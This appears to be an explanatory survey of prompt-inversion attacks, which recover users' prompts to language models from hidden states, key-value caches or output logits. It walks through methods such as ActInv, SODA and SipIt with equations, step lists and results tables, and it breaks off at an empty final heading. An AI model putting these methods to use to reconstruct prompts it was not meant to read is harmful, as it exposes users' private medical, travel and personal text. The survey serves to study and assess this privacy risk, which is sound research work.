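# Recovering prompts from hidden states by optimising embeddings and projecting them to tokens

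## Recovering a prompt from a model's hidden states

Prompt inversion is the recovery of the text given to a language model from its hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. These vectors can leave the user's machine, for example when a phone runs the first few layers and sends the result to a server. A provider may also store them to save computation later. Engineers have often treated hidden states as safe to share, believing that nobody could read them.

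Researchers have found several ways to recover a prompt from a model's hidden states. One is to start with arbitrary input vectors, adjust them until the model's layers turn them into the observed hidden states, and then replace each vector with the nearest entry in the model's vocabulary. Other methods test vocabulary entries one position at a time or train a second model to predict the prompt.

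### From text to hidden states

*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) uses the phrase "It is in the spirit" as an example. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words, parts of words and symbols). Its tokeniser splits the phrase into five tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary: 1026, 318, 287, 262, 4437.

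The model looks up each token's number in its embedding matrix, a table with one row, or embedding, per token. In the version of GPT-2 that Luo, Yu and Xiao describe, each row holds 1,280 numbers, so the five-token phrase becomes a 5 by 1,280 table. At this point, anyone with the embedding matrix can still recover the tokens by matching the rows.

The table then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. The output is a table of the same shape, with one hidden state per position. After the last layer, the model uses the final row to predict the next token.

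GPT-2 and most current chat models are decoder-only, which means that their attention runs in one direction. At position $t$ the layer computes a query $q_t$ and compares it with the keys $k_j$ of positions $j \le t$. It gives each of these positions a weight

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / c)}{\sum_{s \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_s / c)},$$

where $c$ is a fixed scale, and adds up the value vectors $v_j$ in those proportions. No later position enters the sum. So the hidden state at position $t$ depends on tokens 1 to $t$ and on nothing after them, in every layer. This is causal attention, and a good deal of prompt inversion rests on it.

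Luo, Yu and Xiao compare the hidden states of two prompts, "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and the same sentence with "cat" in place of "dog". The first three states must be identical because the prompts are the same up to that point, and the fourth states differ a lot. After the first layer of both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, the states at positions five to eight differed only slightly, although the change of animal earlier in the prompt could have affected them just as much. So each state mostly reflects its own token, at least early in the model.

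### The problem in symbols

Let $V$ be the vocabulary and $|V|$ its size, $d$ the width of the model (the length of each embedding and hidden state) and $n$ the number of tokens in the prompt. The embedding matrix $E$ has $|V|$ rows and $d$ columns, and $E_v$ is the row for token $v$. For a prompt $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, write $E(x)$ for the $n$ by $d$ table of its embeddings. $F$ stands for the model's first layers, up to the one whose output the attacker sees, and $A$ for the observed states, another $n$ by $d$ table with rows $A_1, \dots, A_n$. The task is to find tokens $x$ such that

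$$F(E(x)) = A.$$

Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) formulate the problem in almost the same way in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*. The attacker knows $n$ from the start because $A$ has one row per token. This differs from older work on sentence embeddings, where the attacker has a single pooled vector for the whole text, as Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) point out in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*.

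$A$ contains enough information to identify the prompt. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and, in its 7-billion-parameter version, a width of 4,096. Twenty tokens amount to about 300 bits, while their hidden states consist of 81,920 numbers. The equation also has just one solution, since different prompts almost surely give different states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this under certain conditions in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*.

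Finding that solution by trying every possible prompt is infeasible. With 32,000 possible tokens at each of 20 positions, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ prompts, or about $1.3 \times 10^{90}$. A machine that tried a trillion prompts every second would need about $10^{78}$ seconds to try them all, while the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. With Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of prompts rises to about $10^{102}$.

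Causal attention lets an attacker recover the prompt one token at a time. Since $A_1$ depends only on the first token, the attacker can find that token in at most 32,000 trials, then find the second given the first, and so on, for at most 640,000 trials in total. This is feasible but takes a lot of computation when each trial runs through dozens of layers. The attacker can also use gradients, because $F$ is differentiable with respect to its input vectors, though not with respect to the discrete choice of token.

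### Who gets to see them

Split inference is the clearest case. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol, in which the client looks up the embeddings, runs a few layers (five in the main experiments) and sends $A$ to a server, which runs the rest. The client avoids most of the computation, and the vendor keeps most of the model to itself. The user is supposed to gain privacy because the server receives nothing about the prompt except $A$.

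Petals is a network in which volunteers pool their graphics cards to run models too large for any one card. Each server holds several consecutive layers, while the client keeps the embedding matrix, looks up the rows for the prompt's tokens and sends them to the first server (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, *Petals*, 2022). That server therefore receives $E(x)$ with no layer applied, so inversion is a table lookup. Petals can compress the hidden states sent between servers, so a later server may receive only an approximation of $A$. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), a later paper on Petals, lists the exposure of client data to the servers holding the first layers as a key limitation and suggests using an isolated network for sensitive data.

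Qu and colleagues assume that the client also runs the first share of the layers, which makes the attack harder. With four participants and the 80-layer Llama-65B, the last participant has to invert 60 layers.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) note in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that hidden states from deep layers help to detect factual errors, jailbreaks and backdoors, so a model's owner has a reason to share them with an outside auditor for safety checks. An auditor who is allowed to see the states but not the prompts could then recover the prompts from the states.

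Another possible attacker is whoever holds the key-value cache. Under causal attention, new tokens don't change the states of past tokens, so a provider can store the keys and values of past tokens and reuse them instead of recomputing them (*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, 2026). According to *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025), providers almost always store and move this cache in plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow replies too much. Even services that process prompts inside protected hardware tend to move the cache outside it.

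Each key and value is a linear transform of a hidden state. In the original LLaMA-7B, the transform is a square matrix, and an attacker who knows it can invert it to recover the hidden state. Llama-3 and Qwen project to fewer dimensions, so the transform can't be inverted, and the attacker has to compute keys and values for candidate tokens and compare them with the observed ones.

Some recent models only partly fit this description. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 keep a key-value cache for some layers and, for others, a fixed-size recurrent state that blends all past tokens together. The equation above does not describe a recurrent state, which has no row per position. Recurrent states can still leak information. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inferred private facts and authors' ages from them.

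### What the attacker knows

Most of this literature assumes an honest-but-curious attacker, who does their share of the computation correctly but saves the data they receive. Such an attacker is hard to detect. Qu and colleagues add that the inversion can happen offline, with no deadline, so an attack that takes ten minutes per prompt is still a threat.

A white-box attacker knows $E$ and all the weights in $F$. This assumption is often realistic. In split inference, the server usually belongs to the company that built the model. Petals serves models that anyone can download, and Dong and colleagues observe that its servers need access to all the weights anyway to choose which layers to host. *Hidden No More* (2025) reports nearly perfect recovery of prompts from hidden states when third-party services run open-weights models.

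A grey-box attacker knows only some of the weights. In the version Qu and colleagues study, the client has personalised an open model with LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds to each a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. The client gives each participant the corrections for only that participant's layers, so the attacker knows the public base model but has to guess the corrections in everyone else's layers.

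A black-box attacker knows none of the weights in $F$ but can send their own prompts through the system and record the resulting states, which gives them pairs of text and states to train on. Luo, Yu and Xiao assume roughly this for a Petals-style network, and Dong and colleagues assume it for the auditor. For Petals itself, this assumption makes the attacker weaker than a real one could be, because the weights are public.

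Papers use these labels differently. Luo, Shao and colleagues call their attacker grey-box, but the attacker has the model's weights as well as the cache, which counts as white-box access here.

### What counts as success

Suppose a 20-token prompt contains two names, and an attack gets two tokens wrong. The wrong tokens are far apart, and one of them is inside a name. The usual measures score this single result as follows.

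| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | Positions that hold the right token | 90% |
| Exact match | Prompts in which every token is right | 0% |
| Precision | Correct tokens as a share of the reconstruction | 90% |
| Recall | Correct tokens as a share of the original prompt | 90% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$ | 90% |
| BLEU | Runs of one to four tokens that also occur in the original, combined as a geometric mean | 71% |
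| ROUGE-L | Longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed | 90% |
| Named entities | Names with every token right | 50% |

BLEU drops because each wrong token spoils four of the 17 four-token runs, which leaves nine.

Exact match is the strictest of these measures, and it becomes stricter as prompts get longer. If errors occurred independently at each position, an attack with 90% token accuracy would recover only 12% of 20-token prompts exactly. It would need about 99.5% token accuracy to recover 90% of them. Exact match is nearly useless for very long prompts. Dong and colleagues inverted a 4,112-token medical prompt with an F1 of 86.88, but exact match across their long prompts was zero.

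Real errors are not independent, however, so a formula cannot reliably predict exact match from F1. On Llama-2, with prompts of at most 63 tokens, one of Dong and colleagues' attacks scored an F1 of 88.2 on the states after layer 2 and 87.9 after layer 8, but exact match fell from 52.6% to 6.05%. If F1 is an average over prompts, the prompts that were not recovered perfectly averaged about 75 at layer 2 and 87 at layer 8, so at layer 8 more prompts contained errors but each was, on average, less damaged. In a typical error, the date "2/2/2017" became "två017".

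Whether such errors protect anyone depends on which words they affect. Qu and colleagues inverted 60 layers of Llama-65B on airline reviews and report a token accuracy of 0.884, a BLEU of 0.843 and a named-entity score of 0.661. Names and codes often span several tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole name or code wrong. In one review, the attack recovered most of the passenger's account word for word but gave flight JP650 as "pp250".

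Słowikowski and Majewski found the opposite pattern when attacking the last layer of GPT-2. Most of their errors were on common function words, and they recovered content words almost perfectly, so the exact-match rate understates the leak. Their fastest setting recovered 35% of ten-token web texts exactly, with a mean character-level similarity of 0.800; a slower setting reached 66.9% and 0.918.

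F1 may also ignore token order. Dong and colleagues define token matching as the overlap between two sets of tokens, so "man bites dog" would count as a perfect reconstruction of "dog bites man", although only one of the three words is in the right position. They also score the decoded text with Llama-3's tokeniser, even in attacks on Llama-2, so the original and the reconstruction can differ in length when they are scored.

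Length matters particularly for precision and recall. If the reconstruction and the prompt each have $n$ tokens and $c$ positions agree, precision and recall both equal $c/n$. Yet Fan and colleagues, whose attack produces exactly one token per position, report a precision of 77.74% and a recall of 69.82% in one experiment with seven client-side layers, and their precision is higher than their recall throughout their main results.

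Fan and colleagues must be counting something other than agreement by position. They may be counting distinct tokens. If the prompt is *a b c d* and the reconstruction is *a b c c*, three of the four positions are right, but every distinct token in the reconstruction occurs in the prompt, so precision is 100% and recall is 75%. Counting words after decoding could have a similar effect, since a wrong token without a leading space joins two words into one. Both explanations are guesses. Under either rule, the published figures measure overlap, so a 98% from Fan and colleagues is not directly comparable with a token accuracy of 98% reported elsewhere.

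## Optimising all the embeddings at once

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change them by small amounts to bring the hidden states closer to $A$. A continuous relaxation replaces the tokens with adjustable numbers. The attacker starts with a guess for these numbers, runs it through $F$ and measures the mismatch with $A$, called the loss. The attacker then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each number, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model's weights stay fixed. After a few thousand rounds, the attacker converts the numbers into tokens.

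### Scores or vectors

Researchers have used two kinds of adjustable number. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, gave each position $i$ a list $z_i$ of $|V|$ scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of all the embeddings:

$$s_{iv} = \frac{\exp(z_{iv}/T)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(z_{iu}/T)}, \qquad \hat e_i = \sum_{v \in V} s_{iv} E_v.$$

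For the hidden states of a whole prompt, the attacker then solves

$$\min_{z_1, \dots, z_n} \lVert F(\hat e_1, \dots, \hat e_n) - A \rVert_2^2$$

and reads off the token with the highest score at each position. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. If one token's score is 0.1 above another's, its weight is 1.1 times as large at $T = 1$ and 7.4 times as large at $T = 0.05$, the value that Song and Raghunathan used. A low temperature therefore pushes the average towards a single embedding.

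The newer relaxation drops the scores and adjusts the input vectors themselves:

$$\min_{\hat e \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}} \operatorname{Dist}(F(\hat e), A), \qquad \hat x_i = \arg\min_{v \in V} \operatorname{Dist}(\hat e_i, E_v).$$

The first part is the search, and the second is the projection, which picks the token whose embedding is nearest to the optimised vector. Qu and colleagues use squared Euclidean distance for both parts.

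For Llama-7B, the softmax search has 32,000 variables per position and the direct search has 4,096. The gap is wider in small models with large vocabularies. Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for example, has 151,936 tokens and a width of 896, so the softmax search needs about 170 times as many variables.

The softmax search has more variables than a search over free vectors, but it is more constrained, because an average of real embeddings stays in the region between them. A free vector can drift far from every token embedding. The softmax search also needs no separate projection, since each score already corresponds to a token.

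### The softmax search on larger models

Song and Raghunathan attacked pooled sentence embeddings, trying to recover only the set of words, not their order. On 100,000 sentences from books, the softmax search reached an F1 of 56.7% against an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and 35.6% against a three-layer transformer. Against the 12-layer transformers, it reached 0.9% for BERT and 3.1% for ALBERT.

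They suggested that depth was the problem, because BERT's upper layers are more abstract and a search that matches the top layer may find synonyms or related words instead of the original ones. They then trained a linear map to estimate the average of the input word embeddings from the final vector, and looked for a small set of words whose embeddings combine into that average. This raised F1 to 49.7% on BERT and 62.3% on ALBERT. But it removed both the deep layers and the softmax from the search, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them had caused the problem.

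Qu and colleagues tried the softmax search on a decoder-only model, with one hidden state per position to match. On airline reviews run through Llama-7B, it recovered the following share of tokens:

| Layers inverted | Token accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 0% |
| 16 | 0% |

Guessing the same common token at every position would probably do better. Politis and Pappas (*LLM-Attack Suite*, 2026) scored 2.64% that way on Wikipedia text with GPT-2's vocabulary. On 60 layers of the much larger Llama-65B, the softmax search again recovered 0.4% of tokens, while a direct search with nearest-neighbour projection recovered 38.46% from the same kind of reviews.

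Qu and colleagues attribute the failure to vanishing gradients, and the argument takes only a few lines. Consider one position and drop its index. Let $L$ be the loss and $g = \partial L / \partial \hat e$ its gradient with respect to the input vector. The derivative of the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial s_u}{\partial z_v} = \frac{s_v}{T}(\delta_{uv} - s_u),$$

where $\delta_{uv}$ is 1 if $u = v$ and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule,

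$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = \sum_u \frac{\partial s_u}{\partial z_v}\,(E_u \cdot g) = \frac{s_v}{T}\,(E_v - \hat e) \cdot g.$$

Each token's gradient is proportional to its current weight $s_v$. With 32,000 tokens sharing a total weight of 1, nearly all of these weights are tiny. Adding up the absolute values over the vocabulary gives

$$\sum_v \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} \right| = \frac{1}{T} \sum_v s_v \left| (E_v - \hat e) \cdot g \right|,$$

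which, apart from the factor $1/T$, is just a weighted average of $|(E_v - \hat e) \cdot g|$. However large the vocabulary, the total doesn't grow with it.

Qu and colleagues set $T = 1$ and treat the entries of the embedding matrix as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their theorem states that, with high probability,

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} \right\rVert_1 \le 4 \sigma \lVert g \rVert_2.$$

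For Llama-7B they take $\sigma = 0.025$ and find that $\lVert g \rVert_2$ is usually at most 5. The gradients of all 32,000 scores then add up to at most 0.5, an average of less than $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per score. This agrees with their measurements, in which most of the values lay between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, while the gradient with respect to the input vector did not vanish.

This greatly slows plain gradient descent, which changes each variable by a fixed multiple of its gradient. If all the scores start out equal, then under the theorem's assumptions, one step on the scores moves the input vector $\sigma^2/|V|$ times as far as the same step applied directly to the vector. For Llama-7B, that ratio is about one fifty-millionth. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 multiplies the movement by 400, but it is still about 130,000 times smaller than the direct step. With a learning rate suited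 to the direct search, the softmax search would hardly leave its starting point in 2,000 steps.

### Are small gradients enough to explain it?

Few people would run such a search with plain gradient descent, though. The usual choice is Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. If $r_t$ is a variable's gradient at step $t$, Adam keeps two running averages,

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) r_t, \qquad u_t = \beta_2 u_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) r_t^2,$$

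and changes the variable by $-\gamma\, m_t / (\sqrt{u_t} + \epsilon)$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The standard version also corrects both averages for having started at zero. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, $m_t$ and $\sqrt{u_t}$ would both shrink a thousandfold and the step would stay almost the same. Only $\epsilon$, which prevents division by zero, sets a floor. Its usual value is $10^{-8}$, at least a hundred times smaller than most of the gradients that Qu and colleagues measured.

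So the theorem can explain the zeros in Qu and colleagues' table if the softmax search used plain gradient steps. They write their own search with plain steps but don't name the optimiser for the softmax baseline. Song and Raghunathan used Adam in 2020, with the same settings for all their models, and still got 56.7% on the LSTM but 0.9% on BERT. Something other than gradient size must have caused this difference.

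The gradient formula offers one possible explanation. When a single token has nearly all the weight, $\hat e$ is almost equal to that token's embedding, so $E_v - \hat e$ is close to zero for it, and $s_v$ is close to zero for every other token. All the gradients therefore shrink towards zero, whether or not the token is the right one. Adam can keep the scores moving for a while, but the input vector barely changes until another token's score has nearly caught up. At $T = 0.05$, a lead of 1 in the scores makes one token's weight almost 500 million times another's, so a search that settles early on a wrong token can take a long time to leave it.

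*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) presents SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam), a later method that shows how far a softmax search can get once these problems are under control. Its task is harder than inverting hidden states because the attacker sees only the model's output logits, the scores for every possible next token, and in the main experiments sees them for just one output token. Without hidden states for the earlier positions, the attacker has to recover the whole prompt from those logits.

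SODA starts with all scores at zero and runs Adam on them, with four changes from an ordinary search (the numbers are for the smallest model):

- It leaves out Adam's correction for starting at zero.
- After every step it multiplies all the scores by 0.9.
- Every 50 steps it clears Adam's running averages, and every 1,500 steps it also restarts from random scores.
- At each step it feeds the highest-scoring tokens through the model, and it stops if they reproduce the observed logits.

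Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on 1,000 random strings of tokens for each length from 1 to 10, with up to 100,000 steps per string. The table gives the percentage of strings in which SODA recovered every token.

| Model | Layers | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 4 | 50,257 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 50,257 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
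| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 50,257 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 24 | 151,936 | 93.2 | 67.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36 | 151,936 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

SODA did about equally well on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, although XL has four times as many layers. This suggests that a softmax search doesn't have to fail on a deep model. Prompt length matters far more than depth, and vocabulary size seems to as well.

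Ordinary text was easier to recover than random tokens. On TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, SODA recovered 79.5% of the random strings over all ten lengths, 87.6% of excerpts from Reddit comments and 95.7% of excerpts from children's stories. With 100 random starts, it also recovered some story excerpts of up to 17 tokens. The method takes a lot of computation, and a full run of 100,000 steps on Qwen-2.5-3B took about 25 minutes for one prompt.

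The most useful evidence on the gradient question comes from their ablation, which repeated the test on TinyStories-33M with parts of SODA removed.

| Search | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5% |
| SODA with Adam's usual correction | 45.5% |
| SODA without resets and restarts | 44.2% |
| SODA without the 0.9 decay | 20.0% |
| Softmax search with ordinary Adam | 23.4% |
| Direct embedding search with ordinary Adam | 24.6% |

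The last two rows differ by about one percentage point, and each has a margin of error of 0.8. If the softmax's small gradients seriously hindered optimisation with Adam, the direct search should have done much better.

The decay made the biggest difference. It halves any score in about seven steps unless the gradient renews it, so no token can build a lasting lead. This would prevent the early commitment described above, although Skapars and colleagues don't test that explanation. They conclude that the softmax is better only because it allows the other changes. The ablation doesn't fully establish this because it doesn't include a direct search with resets and restarts, both of which would also work on embeddings.

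These results don't prove that SODA would work on Qu and colleagues' task. Their airline reviews can run to more than 100 words, and SODA was already failing at ten random tokens on most models. Hidden states at every position would give SODA much more information, but these experiments don't show how much that would help. A direct test would run the softmax search on Llama-7B's hidden states twice, once with plain steps and once with Adam. Until someone does this, vanishing gradients are a good explanation if the search uses plain steps, but a poor one if it uses Adam.

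### ActInv

Fan and colleagues' attack, ActInv, is about the simplest form of the direct search. The attacker is the server in split inference, with white-box access.

1. Pick $n$ rows of the embedding matrix at random and stack them into an $n$ by $d$ table, $\hat e$. Each row is a real token's embedding, though almost certainly the wrong one.
2. Run $\hat e$ through the client's layers and compute the cosine distance between the result and $A$.
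3. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to all $n \times d$ numbers in $\hat e$, and update them together with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 2,000 updates.
5. Replace each row of $\hat e$ with the token whose embedding is nearest.

The attacker projects the vectors to tokens only once, at the end of the search, and doesn't run the chosen tokens back through the model to check them.

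The cosine distance between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

so it compares their directions and ignores their lengths. Fan and colleagues chose it with defences in mind. If the client sets some entries of $A$ to zero before sending it, those entries add nothing to the dot product. They don't drop out entirely, however, because the corresponding entries of the attacker's own vector still count towards its length. Ignoring length also means that a distance of zero doesn't quite establish that the hidden states are equal, only that they point the same way.

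Under causal attention, the hidden state at position 10 depends on the first ten input vectors, so when all positions are optimised together, a mismatch there changes all ten. Early in the search, much of this adjustment is misdirected, because position 10 may already hold the right vector and still produce the wrong hidden state if the vectors before it are wrong. The first position doesn't have this problem, and as the early positions settle, mismatches at later positions better reflect errors in their own vectors. Fan and colleagues compare the procedure to ordinary gradient descent on all variables, in contrast to methods that solve for one variable at a time.

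They tested ActInv on two sets of prompts: AlpacaEval, which has 805 general questions and instructions averaging 36 tokens, and iCliniq, which has 7,321 conversations between patients and doctors averaging 112 tokens. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3 and Falcon3, a family from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Each time, the client ran the first five blocks (a block is what we have called a layer so far) and sent the result without defence. Precision and recall are in per cent.

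| Model | AlpacaEval precision | AlpacaEval recall | AlpacaEval ROUGE-L | iCliniq precision | iCliniq recall | iCliniq ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.83 | 98.54 | 0.96 | 99.81 | 98.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100.00 | 99.76 | 0.99 | 99.99 | 99.90 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.77 | 99.59 | 0.99 | 99.94 | 99.84 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.91 | 99.31 | 0.98 | 99.82 | 99.28 | 0.98 |
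| Qwen3-14B | 99.89 | 99.62 | 0.98 | 99.75 | 99.54 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.95 | 99.49 | 0.99 | 99.90 | 99.47 | 0.99 |
| Falcon3-1B | 95.69 | 92.25 | 0.90 | 96.81 | 92.10 | 0.91 |
| Falcon3-3B | 97.89 | 95.83 | 0.95 | 98.48 | 96.17 | 0.96 |
| Falcon3-7B | 98.82 | 97.90 | 0.97 | 98.86 | 97.58 | 0.98 |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.25 | 99.14 | 0.99 | 99.20 | 99.12 | 0.99 |

Even the weakest result would leave a prompt easy to read. A ROUGE-L of 0.90 on a 36-token prompt means three or four tokens are wrong or out of order. The longer medical conversations were no harder to recover than the short questions, whereas longer prompts are much harder for SODA. An attacker with a hidden state for every position gets more data as the prompt gets longer, while SODA uses a single set of logits however long the prompt is.

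Fan and colleagues note that larger models tend to leak more. In Falcon3, recall on AlpacaEval rises from 92.25% at 1 billion parameters to 99.14% at 10 billion. In Qwen3, only the smallest model has noticeably lower recall, and the rest are too close to 100% to show a trend. One possible reason larger models leak more is that the attack always inverts five blocks, so a larger model doesn't make the search deeper, but its wider hidden states give the attacker more numbers to match for each token.

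ActInv recovered prompts from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, a mixture-of-experts model, just as well as from the other Qwen3 models. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model sends a token to a few of its many feed-forward parts. The output can jump when that choice changes, which could have disrupted a gradient-based method like ActInv.

### Why the simple search worked

These results are better than Qu and colleagues would have predicted. They warned that the same plan, a direct search followed by nearest-neighbour projection, would give poor accuracy, because many input vectors far from any real embedding produce nearly the right hidden states, and a search from a random start is likely to end at one of them. The 38.46% on Llama-65B is their result for this plan, and it led them to add a penalty for distance from real embeddings and a more careful way of choosing tokens.

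The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Their results probably differ mainly because Qu and colleagues inverted 60 layers and Fan and colleagues inverted five, since ActInv also gets worse as the client keeps more blocks. ActInv also starts from real embeddings instead of uniform random numbers, and it uses cosine distance and Adam.

There is some evidence that Adam matters. Skapars and colleagues adapted Qu and colleagues' full method to output logits, keeping its plain gradient steps. The adapted method recovered 19.7% of random strings on TinyStories-33M. The direct search with ordinary Adam recovered 24.6% on the same test, without the penalty or the extra work on choosing tokens. But it ran for up to 100,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for the adapted method, so Adam may not account for the whole improvement.

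### How many iterations it takes

Fan and colleagues tracked accuracy on 100 AlpacaEval prompts over the 2,000 iterations of the search. Accuracy rose mostly in the first 1,000 iterations, by which time the meaning of most prompts was clear, and improved little after that. They had set half of the entries in the hidden states to zero as a defence, so accuracy may well level off sooner on undefended states. When Qu and colleagues varied the number of iterations from 500 to 5,000, accuracy also rose steeply at first and then levelled off. Politis and Pappas used only 128 steps for a direct search on GPT-2 through a layer that compresses the hidden states, and still recovered between 19% and 69% of tokens, depending on the depth.

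Fan and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prompt takes about 20 seconds for 1,000 iterations on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. This doesn't match the measurement they base it on, 0.2012 seconds per token for 100 iterations. At that rate, 1,000 iterations would take about 200 seconds, and the full 2,000 nearly seven minutes. Seven minutes is also closer than 20 seconds to their own timing on Qwen3-8B, 7.2 minutes per AlpacaEval prompt.

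## Recovering one token at a time

ActInv adjusts all positions together and never checks the tokens it ends up with. An attacker can instead work from left to right, testing real tokens and settling each position before moving to the next. This works because causal attention makes $A_t$ depend only on the first $t$ tokens, so once the attacker knows the first $t-1$, only token $t$ is unknown. Write $h_t(v)$ for the state that the model computes at position $t$ when token $v$ follows the known prefix. The attacker computes $h_t(v)$ for one candidate after another until the result equals $A_t$.

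A toy model shows the procedure. Its vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *c*, with embeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Its single layer takes each token's embedding and adds the average of the embeddings up to and including that position. The secret prompt is *a b*, and the attacker sees $A_1 = (4, 0)$ and $A_2 = (1, 3)$.

| Candidate | State at position 1 | State at position 2 after *a* | State at position 2 after *b* |
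|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 1) |
| *b* | (0, 4) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |
| *c* | (4, 4) | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |

At position 1 only *a* gives (4, 0), so the first token is *a*. The attacker then computes the state for each token that could follow *a*, and only *b* gives (1, 3). This takes at most six checks, three per position, compared with up to nine if the attacker tried every two-token prompt. The saving is far larger for a real prompt.

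The last column shows what happens if the attacker wrongly chooses *b* first. No candidate at position 2 then gives (1, 3), so the search gets stuck. An early mistake therefore harms the recovery of every later token, but it is easy to notice.

### SipIt

Nikolaou and colleagues published an algorithm of this kind, SipIt (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates), in October 2025, alongside their proof that different prompts almost surely give different states. The attacker has the weights, the observed states and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and starts from an empty prompt.

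1. Propose a token that the search hasn't yet tried at this position.
2. Run the recovered prefix and the proposed token $v$ through the model, and measure the Euclidean distance between $h_t(v)$ and $A_t$. This is the discrete check.
3. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, accept the token, add it to the prefix and move to the next position.
4. Otherwise, exclude the token at this position and return to step 1.

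Step 1 doesn't specify which token to propose. The simplest rule picks an untried token at random, and on average tries about half the vocabulary before finding the right one. The other rule uses gradients, as Słowikowski and Majewski describe in their July 2026 comparison of their own method with the released SipIt code. The code optimises a free vector at the current position, much as in the direct search, but after every step it projects the vector to the nearest token and checks that token immediately. If the check fails, the code bans the token and tries the next nearest.

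The gradients affect only the order in which tokens are proposed. If they point in the wrong direction, the search takes longer, but it still can't accept a wrong token, because every token has to pass the check. The search never proposes a banned token again, so it must reach the right one within $|V|$ checks. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, given exact states, SipIt recovers the whole prompt with probability one in at most $n|V|$ checks. The probability is over the model's random initial weights, not over prompts, so with probability one the method works on every prompt.

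### How much noise it can take

In practice the observed state rarely equals the computed one to the last digit. Nikolaou and colleagues' second theorem says how large the difference may be. Take the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens after the true prefix,

$$\Delta_t = \min_{v \neq v'} \lVert h_t(v) - h_t(v') \rVert_2,$$

and suppose that the attacker sees $A_t + e_t$ instead of $A_t$. If $\lVert e_t \rVert_2 < \Delta_t / 2$ at every position, SipIt still recovers the prompt with probability one, in at most $n|V|$ checks.

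The proof applies the triangle inequality once. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ at least as large as the noise but smaller than $\Delta_t/2$, the right token passes the check. If a wrong token passed too, both tokens' states would lie within $\varepsilon$ of the observed state, and so within $2\varepsilon < \Delta_t$ of each other, which contradicts the definition of $\Delta_t$.

In the toy model, the smallest gap at position 2 is 3, so the theorem allows noise of any length below 1.5. Suppose noise moves the observed state from (1, 3) to (2, 3). It is now 1 away from the state for *b*, 2 from that for *c* and about 3.6 from that for *a*. With a tolerance of 1.2, only *b* passes. With 0.5, no token passes, and SipIt as published has no rule for that case. With 2.5, both *b* and *c* pass, and the attacker gets whichever was tested first.

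Recovery therefore depends on the tolerance, but the theorem doesn't include a way to choose it. The gap $\Delta_t$ changes with every prefix, and computing it exactly requires running the whole vocabulary through the model, which using gradients is meant to avoid. In practice, an attacker would pick one value that works on test prompts and hope it works on others.

The theorem is too pessimistic in another respect. $\Delta_t$ is the gap between the two closest tokens in the entire vocabulary, and the correct token may not be one of them. An attacker who tests every token and takes the nearest needs no tolerance, only noise below half the distance from the correct token to its closest rival. Noise also doesn't build up along the prompt as long as the recovered tokens are correct, because the attacker feeds those tokens back into the model rather than the noisy states.

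### What SipIt recovered

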